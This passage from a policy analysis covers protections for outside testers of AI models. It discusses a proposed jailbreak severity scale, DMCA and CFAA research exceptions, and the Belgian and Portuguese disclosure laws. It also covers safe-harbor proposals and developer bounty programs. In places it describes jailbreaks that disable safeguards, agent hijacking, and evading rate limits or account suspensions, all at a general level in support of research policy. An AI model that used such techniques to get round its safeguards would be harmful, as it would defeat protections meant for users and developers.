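A fixed period also applies equally to a jailbreak that produces a rude joke and one that produces a working cyberattack. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

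The level depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It scores highest if the technique is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

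If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can be raised but never lowered. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a combination with other known jailbreaks, and the lack of a near-term mitigation. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

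Suppose a tester spends three months developing a conversation that makes a model write working attacks on several popular programs, which no public tool can do. It requires an experienced user and about 20 attempts, and some of the attacks fail. The tester has told only the developer. The grades below assume that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and that a total of 1 to 4 is CJS-1, 5 to 8 is CJS-2, 9 to 12 is CJS-3 and anything higher is CJS-4.

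| Criterion | Reported privately | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |
| Level | CJS-2 | CJS-3 |

If free tools could write the same attacks a year later, capability gain would fall to zero and the jailbreak would become CJS-0, even if the model's behavior had not changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw.

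### Severity and the length of a wait

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently it responds to a jailbreak. Lawmakers or companies could also use it to set how long the finder must wait before publishing, but it is unclear whether greater severity should lengthen or shorten the wait. Publishing a severe jailbreak would help attackers more, but people are also in more danger while the developer delays. Project Zero, for example, allows only seven days for vulnerabilities under attack.

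Either rule would work badly with parts of the draft. A jailbreak with no near-term mitigation can move up a level. Longer waits at higher levels would therefore keep finders silent longest about the flaws that developers are least able to fix, where silence achieves least, while shorter waits would give developers the least time for the hardest problems. Discoverability is also a problem because it depends partly on whether the finder publishes, which is the decision the grade is supposed to guide. In the invented example, the jailbreak is CJS-2 if the tester stays silent and CJS-3 if the tester publishes it. A rule about waiting would have to grade the jailbreak as if it were already public.

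The scale is also too narrow to set waiting periods for AI flaws in general. A flaw that makes a model recite a novel or produce a biased shortlist gives an attacker no new cyber capability, so it would be rated CJS-0 however much harm it did. The draft has no criterion for the number of developers affected, which matters a good deal for how long a coordinated fix takes. By contrast, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty program that Mozilla started, describes a score in which 40 percent of the total depends on the share of vendors and models on which a jailbreak works.

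Software security has already had trouble with deadlines based on severity. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies long used a severity score, CVSS, to decide how quickly to install patches, until a government directive replaced that approach. The score did not account for whether attackers were using a vulnerability or could reach the affected system. A jailbreak's danger also depends on the system it affects, so the same prompt matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

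If the developer grades severity, its incentives depend on how the grade affects the wait. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies grade jailbreaks by criteria that are often secret, and have reason to understate severity because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Where a high grade shortens the wait, understating severity also gives the developer more time. Where a high grade lengthens the wait, a developer that wants silence has reason to overstate severity, and the draft's open-ended grounds for raising a level would make that easy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

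A developer can still be right to give a flaw a low grade. Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Moussouris read the paper independently and reached much the same view, while US officials treated the technique as a serious threat. CNAS would have government agencies do the grading, but in this case the government's first assessment looks less accurate than the developer's. A fixed maximum wait would limit the damage from a mistaken or self-serving grade, whoever assigns it, because the grade could then shorten the wait but not extend it.

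## What happens when a statute makes notice a condition of protection?

Some laws already protect security researchers only if they contact somebody. The oldest American example is section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans circumventing access controls and has contained two research exceptions since 1998. One exception requires the researcher to ask for permission, and the other requires the researcher to get it.

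The first exception, subsection (g) in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, covers encryption research, meaning work to find flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, must need to break the encryption for the research, and must have made "a good faith effort to obtain authorization" beforehand. The research also must not infringe copyright or violate another law. The researcher only has to try to get authorization, so the exception can still apply if the owner refuses or never answers. Subsection (g) therefore works as a notice condition in which the notice is a request for permission.

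The statute does not strictly require researchers to report their results. To decide whether a researcher qualifies, a court must consider whether and when the researcher told the copyright owner about the findings, how the researcher spread them, and whether the researcher is studying, working or trained in the field. The statute gives these factors no weights, so a self-taught researcher who published without telling the owner might still qualify, but could not be sure until a judge ruled. Cautious researchers therefore had good reason to treat the factors as duties. A 2002 conference slide on the website of the computing association USENIX lists "Results must be given to rightsholder" among the conditions, which is stricter than the statute.

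The second exception, subsection (j), covers security testing. It defines this as accessing a computer, system or network solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator". Unauthorized work therefore does not qualify. Here too, a court considers what the tester did with the findings, including whether they shared them directly with the developer.

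Congress added subsection (j) late, out of concern that the encryption exception might be too narrow. The conference report, which Digital Law Online quotes, mentions companies that test their own protections or hire specialists to do it, cases in which permission is no obstacle. The drafters seem to have thought less about outsiders who test another company's product, although the National Academies' *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) soon pointed out that security researchers routinely circumvented protections in their work.

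The power subsection (j) gives a vendor depends on who owns the computer. Someone testing her own phone can authorize the test herself. But a hosted AI model runs on computers that belong to the developer or its cloud provider, so an outside tester would need the developer's consent, and the developer could block the study by not replying.

Both exceptions also fail if the researcher violates another law, and the statute specifically names the CFAA, the federal hacking law. A researcher found to have lacked authorization under the CFAA therefore loses the copyright exception too.

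### Exemptions that expire

Section 1201 also lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular classes of works for three years at a time. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban hinders or will probably hinder uses of those works that do not infringe copyright.

Researchers turned to this procedure because the permanent exceptions left many of them unprotected. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* describes good-faith researchers working in fear of lawsuits and prosecution under two laws that contained no general, permanent exemption for them. In the 2015 round, the cryptographer Matthew Green filed comments on a proposed class for good-faith testing of programs, databases and devices. The Librarian granted a narrower exemption that year and has since widened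 it. In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that researchers also comply with other laws, such as the CFAA. A CFAA violation is still illegal, but it no longer disqualifies the researcher from the copyright exemption.

The security research exemption does not require researchers to tell the vendor anything before or after a test. They can test a device they have lawfully acquired without anyone's permission, but they need the owner's permission to test someone else's computer. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

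The Copyright Office could have followed subsection (g) and given weight to notice. A likely reason it didn't is that it has to answer only a narrow question, whether the ban interferes with lawful uses of copyrighted works. The date a vendor learns of a bug has little bearing on whether anyone copied its program. The Office has said that many of the activities people bring to it have little to do with copyright's core concerns.

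Unlike the permanent exceptions, the temporary exemption expires. It also covers only the act of circumvention, and a separate part of section 1201 bans distributing circumvention tools. Subsections (g) and (j) both allow some tools. A researcher relying on the temporary exemption is allowed to break a lock but may not be free to share the program that breaks it.

Renewal has at least become routine. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions in 2026, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the exemption for good-faith security research, so that protection should continue until October 2030.

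### The 2024 petition for AI research

In the previous triennial rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their findings and methods. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) summarizes the petition and its denial.

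Weiss's supporters included the bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, the policy firm OpenPolicy, and a group of academics including Longpre. They wanted to widen the exemption beyond bias research to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover toxic, infringing and otherwise harmful outputs. They worried that the existing exemption protected only people looking for security flaws. The flaw a researcher finds by making a model discriminate by race may not count as a security flaw.

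The opponents were ACT, a trade group for app developers; the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators, a coalition of creative industries. They were mostly concerned with films, music and software. The disc licensors feared that the exemption would cover disc players with AI features. The opponents also argued that the supporters had not identified any access control they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the developers' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to set aside.

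The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register on exemptions, sided with the researchers. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the agency would have supported an AI exemption modeled on the one for security research.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended denying the exemption but accepted much of the researchers' case. She thought their work would probably qualify as fair use. She also declined to adopt wording, proposed by the exemption's own supporters, that would have required authorization from the system's owner or operator. The researchers complained that developers would not authorize them, and a researcher with the developer's authorization would not need an exemption. Her objection applies equally to subsection (j).

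The petition failed because the Register did not think section 1201 was causing the researchers' problems. The researchers had named accounts, rate limits and safeguards as barriers. She agreed that a password system is a classic access control and that hacking into one could violate section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a suspension enters a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention.

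A rate limit caps how many queries a user can send in a given time. Researchers told the Office that they got around such limits by waiting longer between queries, a method OpenAI's documentation explains. The Register considered this closer to compliance than to circumvention. The researchers also mentioned switching between internet addresses, and the Register doubted, on thin evidence, that this was circumvention either.

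Safeguards include filters, hidden instructions to the model and safety training. The Register concluded that these safeguards do not control access in the sense of the statute, because users do not have to supply anything like a key, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. As far as she could tell from the evidence, the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. A developer may punish the user for a jailbreak, but does so by enforcing its terms of service.

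The supporters' examples also involved companies suspending or banning accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented. One study left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiments because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. In the Midjourney case, the company banned the artist, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Nobody showed that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201.

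The Register also found no concrete example of a study that researchers had abandoned for fear of section 1201. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people rarely publish accounts of studies they did not begin. But the supporters included many of the people most likely to know of such cases, and they had two rounds of comments and a hearing to describe one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the denial as partly good news, because it implies that common methods of testing AI models do not violate section 1201. But this is an agency's reading of a limited record, and a court could disagree. The Register also said she was not approving the conduct. The Center warns that breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and opening a second account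 after a suspension still carries a risk under the CFAA.

The same reading presumably helps people who copy models, since jailbreaks and fresh accounts would not be circumvention whether a safety tester or a distiller used them. Section 1201 is therefore of little use against model extraction, whatever conditions its exceptions contain.

### The Justice Department's promise

The CFAA has no research exception, but in May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing solely to find or fix a security flaw, with care to avoid harm and mainly to promote safety, a definition Longpre and colleagues later extended to AI. The researcher does not have to notify anybody, but reporting promptly to the developer would be useful evidence of good faith, and demanding money in return for silence would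 be evidence against it.

The policy guides only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. States have their own computer crime laws, and companies can still sue under the CFAA or for breach of contract. A company that dislikes a study has therefore lost the chance of a federal prosecution, but its lawyers can still threaten to sue.

It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all such research. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI. As with the copyright exemption, the problem is that the definition refers only to security flaws.

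### Belgium's 24 hours

Belgium protects researchers by statute, and notice is the main condition. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities* announced a first version for February 2023. The current basis is a law of April 26, 2024, which lets people report vulnerabilities without fear of criminal or civil prosecution, according to news.belgium.be (2024). Intigriti's *New Belgian legal framework gives safe harbor to ethical hackers* (2023) notes that the rules apply to every organization, even those that have never invited anyone to test their systems.

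In Belgium, a researcher can normally start without telling anyone. After finding a potential vulnerability, she has 24 hours to send a short notice to both the organization responsible and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), the national authority. The notice must identify the affected systems and describe the problem in simple terms. She must send a full report within 72 hours of the discovery. Both periods start when she should reasonably have known about the vulnerability, after a reasonable time to check it. If she misses either deadline, she loses legal protection.

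The researcher must also act without fraudulent intent and do only what is necessary and proportionate to prove the vulnerability exists. She may not publish without the CCB's agreement. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* adds that the CCB must keep her identity confidential if she asks. She needs an agreement in advance to test some systems, such as those of the police, the intelligence services and the courts.

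The Belgian law thus gives a public agency, not the vendor, the power to block publication, and the vendor has no veto over ordinary testing either. The agency is less likely than the vendor to be embarrassed by the findings. But if the agency is slow to answer, the researcher has to stay quiet, just as she would with a slow vendor. CERT/CC's policy avoids this problem by setting a publication date in advance.

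The deadlines can also discourage researchers from reporting late. Under a strict reading, a researcher who realizes after 30 hours that she should have sent the first notice has already lost her protection. Reporting now would give the organization written evidence that she had been in its systems, so her safest course may be to say nothing, even though the law is meant to encourage reporting. The CCB may well be lenient in practice, but it tells researchers in its guidance that they have no general exclusion of liability and must scrupulously comply with every condition.

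These rules would be even harder to follow for flaws in AI models. Nasr's team recognized on July 31, 2023 that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data, and told OpenAI on August 30. If Belgian rules had applied and the deadlines had run from July 31, the first notice would have been due on August 1 and the full report on August 3. The team was careful by most standards, but it would have lost its protection. The rule is not unreasonable, since a first notice of a few sentences would have been easy to write, but it requires a habit of prompt reporting that academic researchers do not have.

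The limit on what is necessary is also hard to apply to AI models. One request is often enough to demonstrate a software vulnerability, but measuring a small bias in a model can take thousands, and it is unclear whether that is the minimum needed to show the flaw exists or is excessive. This may not matter for bias, because the Belgian rules concern vulnerabilities in networks and information systems, and a biased answer is probably not one. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a company's files is more likely to count as one.

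### Portugal's 2025 amendment

Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The new Article 8-A, titled "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", excuses some acts that would otherwise count as illegal access or interception, according to CyberMaterial's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law For Researchers* (2025). Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity* gives April 3, 2026 as the effective date of Decree-Law 125/2025, which contains the article.

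Portugal requires researchers to report their findings immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center (CNCS), according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* also lists the data protection regulator as a recipient. "Immediately" is less precise than Belgium's 24-hour limit. It may allow a court to excuse a short delay, but researchers cannot know in advance how short the delay must be.

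The law also bans certain methods outright. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* lists denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), social engineering, phishing, stealing credentials and installing malware. Researchers must not copy data unnecessarily, and they must keep any data they obtain secret and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the vulnerability. It is unclear how far this secrecy requirement restricts publication, since a researcher can usually describe a flaw without revealing the data. The article's title refers only to punishment, so a company may still be able to sue for damages.

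Notice tells the developer that somebody has been testing its model, but the deletion rule, if obeyed, would leave a copyist with no outputs to train on. As written, however, the rule would work badly for many AI flaws. The ten days run from the fix, and some AI flaws are never fixed, so a researcher could keep the data indefinitely. If the developer fixed the flaw quickly, an honest researcher would have to destroy the outputs that other scientists need to check the results.

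### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has been working on a comparable reform but has not finished it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, the Federal Ministry of Justice introduced a draft law in November 2024 to protect researchers who report flaws to vendors in good faith. Under the draft, a researcher would need to intend to report the flaw to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), and could do only what was necessary to find it. This would avoid Belgium's problem with missed deadlines because protection would depend on the researcher's intention, but prosecutors and defendants would argue about what that intention was.

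The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft lapsed before parliament could pass it. There is no sign that an equivalent protection had become law by late 2026. *Policy Pulse* reported in August 2026 on a different German draft, which would order the BSI to pass zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know about, to the foreign intelligence service. If both ideas became law, a researcher might hesitate to send the BSI the report that would earn her protection. (The same issue of the newsletter describes a Latvian proposal, open for comment since July 29, that would give researchers express permission to probe the systems of organizations covered by the country's cybersecurity law.)

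Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defense for security research. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to change it. But in July 2026 *Policy Pulse* noted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, stopped well short of the reform researchers wanted. That month, four allied governments published guidance recommending that organizations offer safe harbors, but it does not change any statute. For now, a researcher in Britain needs the owner's permission to be legally safe.

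### The regimes side by side

The table includes the German draft for comparison. "Findings" means what the researcher learned from the test.

| Regime | Notice or permission | Recipient | Time limit | Who controls publication | Cost of a missed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(g), encryption research | Request for permission; notice of findings counts in the researcher's favor | Copyright owner | Request before the test; no fixed date for findings | Researcher, but a court weighs how she published | No request, no exception; a late report only counts against her |
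| Section 1201(j), security testing | Permission | Owner or operator of the computer | Before the test | Researcher, within the terms of the permission | No exception |
| Temporary security research exemption | Neither for her own device; permission for other people's computers | Owner, where permission is necessary | Before the test, where permission is necessary | Researcher | No exemption |
| Justice Department policy | Neither | Nobody | None | Researcher | No notice step to miss; bad faith can lead to charges |
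| Belgium | Notice; permission for some state systems | The organization and the CCB | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CCB | Loss of legal protection |
| Portugal | Notice | Owner and CNCS; Hackread adds the data protection regulator | Immediately; deletion of data ten days after the fix | Unclear | The act may be a crime again |
| Germany, 2024 draft | Intention to give notice | Operator, manufacturer or BSI | None | Not addressed | No protection |
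| United Kingdom | Permission | Owner | Before the test | Owner, through the terms of the permission | Possible prosecution |

The two kinds of notice rule have opposite weaknesses. Under subsection (g), a late report is one factor among several, so an honest mistake doesn't necessarily forfeit protection, but researchers can't be sure of protection beforehand. In Belgium, researchers can be sure of protection if they follow every step, but may lose it by reporting a few hours late. An AI statute could both guarantee protection to anyone who reports within a set period and let a court excuse late reports that did no harm, a combination that none of the laws in the table offers.

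None of them prevents a developer from closing an account, either. This matters less in traditional security research, because a researcher can buy a router and test it at home. The Register's 2024 decision was based largely on this difference. A notice rule copied from Belgium into an AI statute would protect a tester from lawsuits and prosecution, but the developer could still end the study by closing the tester's account on the day it received the notice.

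(China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also set reporting duties, but the main question they raise is who should receive the reports.)

### How often do researchers use these protections?

Hardly any figures exist. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many researchers in Belgium kept protection by meeting the deadlines or lost it by missing them. Portugal's rule has been in force for only eight months. The effect of the Justice Department's policy is especially hard to measure, since a decision not to charge someone usually leaves no public trace. For section 1201, the best available evidence is the 2024 record, in which supporters of an AI exemption could not point to any threat against an AI researcher under that section.

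A case in Malta shows what can happen without such a statute. *Protecting Good Faith Security Research*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, recounts that students found flaws in an application and reported them to its developers. The authorities charged the students under the country's Computer Misuse Act, and they eventually received a presidential pardon. The government responded with an interim policy on good-faith research. The students had given the kind of notice that earns protection under Belgian law, but no Maltese rule protected them for giving it, and telling the developers exposed them to prosecution.

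## What have AI researchers asked for, and what have developers promised?

Because few laws protect people who test AI models, researchers have mostly asked developers for protection. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for outside testing, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the letter's organizers. Many developers had already made a general pledge at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By early 2025 some of them paid for reports of security flaws, but few protected people who did safety research.

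In the 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues asked each developer for two promises. Researchers need both promises to study a hosted model. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any of its own terms that forbade the work. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize the researcher's account.

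The survey behind the proposal covered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any way to appeal a suspension. Most of the existing legal safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear what those phrases included. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models, but testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack, which would rule out training another model on it.

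In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had put in scope, avoid disrupting them, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies. Developers would also offer independent and timely review of research proposals, restore accounts they had wrongly restricted, and not limit research on the grounds that it might hurt the company.

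### Who would vet researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal safe harbor would depend on what people did, not on who they were, and that a court could check this afterwards. Someone who posed as a researcher to misuse a model and broke the rules would have no more protection than before. They take this argument from a 2022 proposal to protect people who study social media platforms.

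The argument works fairly well for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at the evidence, but less well for suspensions. A developer has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious account while the queries are still arriving, and a copyist may finish before anyone has judged the user's conduct. Longpre and colleagues accept that a technical safe harbor may need some review in advance, or at least when a suspension occurs.

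Some AI researchers would prefer that developers leave the vetting of researchers to universities, nonprofits or government bodies. This could start with a network of partners chosen with help from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources. Each partner would get its own API keys, decide who could use them and answer for any misuse. Meta had already allowed outside research on its social media data with the University of Michigan as intermediary.

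The proposal's appendix sketches a procedure in which a researcher files a form before testing. The form gives her name, API key, affiliation, research topic and timeline, and lists the sensitive topics on which she expects to violate the usage policy. If the developer's systems later flag her account, its staff look for the form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. Otherwise, they check whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations match her plan, and whether she has published flaws without disclosing them first. If the developer still has concerns, it can suspend her, but would contact her institution and give its reasons. She could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would decide within perhaps 30 days.

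The form would give the developer a stated purpose to compare with the traffic. But the developer could still suspend the account before hearing an appeal. Thirty days is a long time for a study that needs the same version of a model throughout.

The affiliation check would also exclude some of the people the proposal was meant to help. Reid Southen, who co-wrote the proposal, is an independent artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended. He would probably fail the check unless an institution vouched for him. Longpre and colleagues themselves warn that developers might accept only a few partners or leave out those more critical of them.

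### Standard reports and a coordination center

A year later, 34 authors published a second call, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which dealt more with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel, who summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer about a flaw that also affects others.

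The researcher's main duty would be to fill out a standard flaw report. It would list the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies the flaw violates, and tags to help developers set priorities. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also report how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.

Developers would have to publish a disclosure policy that covered safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and provide more than an email address for reports. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. Developers could also pay rewards for flaws. They would promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken their rules. This wording favors the researcher because the developer would need evidence of a violation, whereas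 the company's own judgment was enough under the safe harbors that Meta and Anthropic offered in 2024.

Anonymous reporting is hard to reconcile with the 2024 proposal, which would have linked each report to the researcher's registration form. An anonymous reporter gives up the main evidence that she planned a legitimate study. A trusted third party could confirm her registration without revealing her name, but neither proposal describes this.

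The second call also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the disclosure period and help settle requests for more time, so the developer could not extend the deadline alone. Affiliates of 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, helped write the paper, but that does not commit those organizations to any of it.

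### Protection judged afterwards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses professional auditors, who would examine developers' internal records as well as their products. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and a developer could sue over a critical finding that hurt its share price. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. To address this, the paper recommends a safe harbor that protects auditors and good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions.

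To be protected, researchers and auditors would have to disclose flaws responsibly, avoid exfiltrating or misusing sensitive information, and avoid conduct that independently violated the law. They would also have to show that they had met these conditions, though this could be decided after a dispute arose. The developer would therefore not need to know about a study before it started. But researchers would have to begin without knowing for certain that they were protected, and they would bear the burden of proof that the 2025 call would have put on the developer.

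The ban on exfiltration suits auditors better than it suits people who test a public model. An auditor who leaves with training records has clearly taken sensitive information, but a distiller who saved millions of a public model's ordinary replies might not have breached the ban. To exclude distillers, a safe harbor would have to restrict what people do with the outputs, as Cohere's terms did.

The condition about other laws could also exclude safety research. If Congress banned model extraction in broad terms, a safety study that happened to fall under the ban might lose its safe harbor. The Librarian of Congress removed a similar condition from the copyright exemption in 2021. Brundage and colleagues worry instead that a carelessly written safe harbor would leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm, and they want the protection to be narrow. They add that developers can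 make much the same promises in their own policies without waiting for legislation.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise of this kind that any of its customers can adopt.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere with the work. It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will, on request, make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

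These commitments resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. They lack the technical half, because the company does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. If the company suspended her for breaking a term it had waived, she could argue that the suspension defeats the waiver, but she would not have access to her account in the meantime.

The researcher must be trying to find or fix a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", take care to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. "Unintended outcome" is broad enough to cover biased or plagiarized outputs, but the requirement about how findings are used is narrower. Southen's work mainly protected artists whose images Midjourney had reproduced, who were not necessarily Midjourney users.

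The statement lists conduct that may forfeit protection, such as withholding findings until the company pays, or taking sensitive data. It also lists reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". This clause addresses distillation more directly than a ban on exfiltration does, and it applies only when the purpose is to compete. A researcher who trained a small model on saved outputs to study how a flaw spreads would have a reasonable claim to protection, while a company that sold the resulting model would not.

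HackerOne's text requires no permission before testing and sets no waiting period before publication, although researchers should ask the company in advance about doubtful cases. But it covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, this would exclude a tester whose attacks all failed, unless she reported the failures.

In its guidance for customers, HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. This advice is about security research, but the reasons for it apply equally to AI. According to the same guidance, HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to choose the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Adopting the AI safe harbor does not widen the list of systems and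 topics that a program covers, so a developer could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks.

It is unclear whether any major AI developer has adopted the text. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters and mentions Anthropic only as a customer, which does not show that Anthropic has accepted these terms.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI has accepted a wider range of flaw reports from outsiders since 2023, though mostly from people who apply. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's first bug bounty program, which opened that year, excluded model safety problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

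In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and weaknesses in its account controls. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix, so part of the 2023 objection remains. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns that researchers can apply to join.

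One of those campaigns became an ongoing program in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test on GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. There is good reason to keep secret a prompt that might help somebody make a biological weapon, but the agreement, depending on its wording, could also keep a tester from saying that the safeguards had failed.

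OpenAI now rewards some findings that are close to what someone distilling its models would want. In 2024 it threatened to cut off users who probed the hidden reasoning of its o1 models. The 2026 program accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of ways to evade suspensions or controls on automated use. OpenAI evidently thinks outsiders can study these methods safely if they apply first and report what they find.

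A bounty program is still a weaker promise than a safe harbor because it sets out what the company will pay for, which may differ from what it will tolerate. Someone whose study is out of scope may have no promise of payment or tolerance. For ordinary security testing, OpenAI refers people to a policy that explains how to request authorization. Its policy on issuing identification numbers for vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

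### The European code of practice

The strongest commitment shared by several major developers is in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation.

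The safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, does commit its signatories to protect outside testers. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already known to be safe. This access includes the models' reasoning, where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing their findings. This amounts to both the legal and the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues requested.

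Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, under which the developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. A developer that received a report on September 9, 2025, the day the book researchers sent theirs, could have delayed publication until October 21. Those researchers waited until after December 9. (The code deals with systemic risks from the most advanced models, and recited novels might not count.)

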